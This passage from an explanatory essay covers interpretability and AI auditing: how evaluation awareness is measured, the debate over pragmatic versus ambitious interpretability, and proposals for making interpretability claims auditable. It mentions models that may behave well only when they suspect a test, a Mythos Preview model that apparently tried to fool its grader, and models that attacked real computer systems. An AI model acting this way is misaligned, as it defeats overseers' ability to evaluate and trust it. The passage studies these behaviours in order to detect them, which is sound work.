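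A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters because it may behave well only when it has that suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions in each of Opus 4.6's answers and counted the answer as suspicious if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. By this measure, more than 5% of answers were suspicious on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never stated its suspicion. The measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards believing it was in a test and fell when they steered it away from that belief.

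The percentages don't mean much by themselves. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

Checking more positions would raise the figure even if the model stayed the same, so the researchers recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

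Internal evidence was most useful when it led to something that people could check in another way. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. Researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in Russian. They searched the data and found such examples, so the evidence for them depended little on how reliable the descriptions were.

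### How much understanding to aim for

Results like these have divided researchers over how much of a network they should try to understand. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose starting from a safety problem and measuring progress on a proxy task, a test researchers can run today that stands in for the problem. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only if these fail. In his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites as one example Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested, where simple steering proved very useful.

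*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports this approach, warns that a proxy task can diverge from the problem it stands for. If a team kept adjusting its probe until it caught every prompt that used either of two particular jailbreaks, the probe would score perfectly but might be no better at catching a third. The remedy is to keep testing on new cases, which someone has to devise.

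A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision* objects that the most important breakthroughs are hard to justify in advance. Newton, for example, couldn't have predicted the uses of a theory of mechanics before inventing it. This is a fair point about how a field should spend its time, but it doesn't give an auditor who has to report next month a reason to wait for a fuller explanation.

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who built the weight-sparse models, defends the more ambitious aim of understanding networks fully. Gao compares this to debugging software, where programmers need to know what caused a bug to be sure that a change has fixed it, because a symptom that disappears may return.

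One critic replied that no human could hold that much detail in mind. Even if Gao settled for being able to answer any particular question given enough time, the critic argued, being certain of one answer would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network invalidates it, which takes the same detail. If certainty isn't necessary, the two programmes differ less than they seem to. The critic's argument is convincing for questions about whether something is absent. It is less convincing for the rigged calculator, where people could learn why the model wrote 491 without being certain about the whole network.

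Cammarata offers some new support for the ambitious programme, arguing that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis. Even if it holds for language models, knowing what each neuron responds to would not explain how the neurons work together.

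Anthropic's interpretability team had pursued the ambitious aim for years, but changed its priorities over the year to December 2026. Lindsey attributes the change more to the state of AI than to the failure of any single method. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes. Models have also attacked real computer systems, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. The team now concentrates on monitoring for misbehaviour that models don't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Lindsey doesn't think the monitoring tools are reliable enough yet to be the main defence.

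Most of these questions are about why a particular model did a particular thing, and a partial explanation can often answer them. The change is much less useful to an auditor who needs to rule out every hidden aim. The ambitious programme might eventually have helped with that, but fewer people now work on it.

### Auditing the explanations

If people are going to rely on internal evidence, somebody also has to check it. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, point out that the two conflicting accounts of how networks combine the elements of a group had both passed peer review. They propose three additions to peer review:

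- a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time;
- guidelines that experts develop from this material and keep revising;
- a system that records which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on.

The last would be especially useful to an auditor. For example, the claim that Mythos Preview tried to fool its grader depends on the descriptions of its activations being accurate. Anyone who later found that such descriptions often mention a grader when the activations don't represent one would know to recheck this claim.

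*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recommends trying a method on a case where there is nothing to find. It illustrates why with a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Likewise, an auditor who checks 1,000 features for a link with deception, and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive on each, should expect about 50 false links even if none of the features is related to deception.

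Several interpretability methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A researcher can check for this problem by running the same analysis on a network with random weights. If the explanation looks just as good there, it isn't evidence of what training produced.

The guidelines will need checking too. Lan and colleagues say a circuit contains nothing unnecessary only if removing any single component makes it match the network less well. A circuit with a duplicate pair of heads would fail this condition, which is why Wang and colleagues tested each head after removing others. Lan and colleagues say their guidelines should stay open to revision and that passing them shouldn't count as proof that a study is right.
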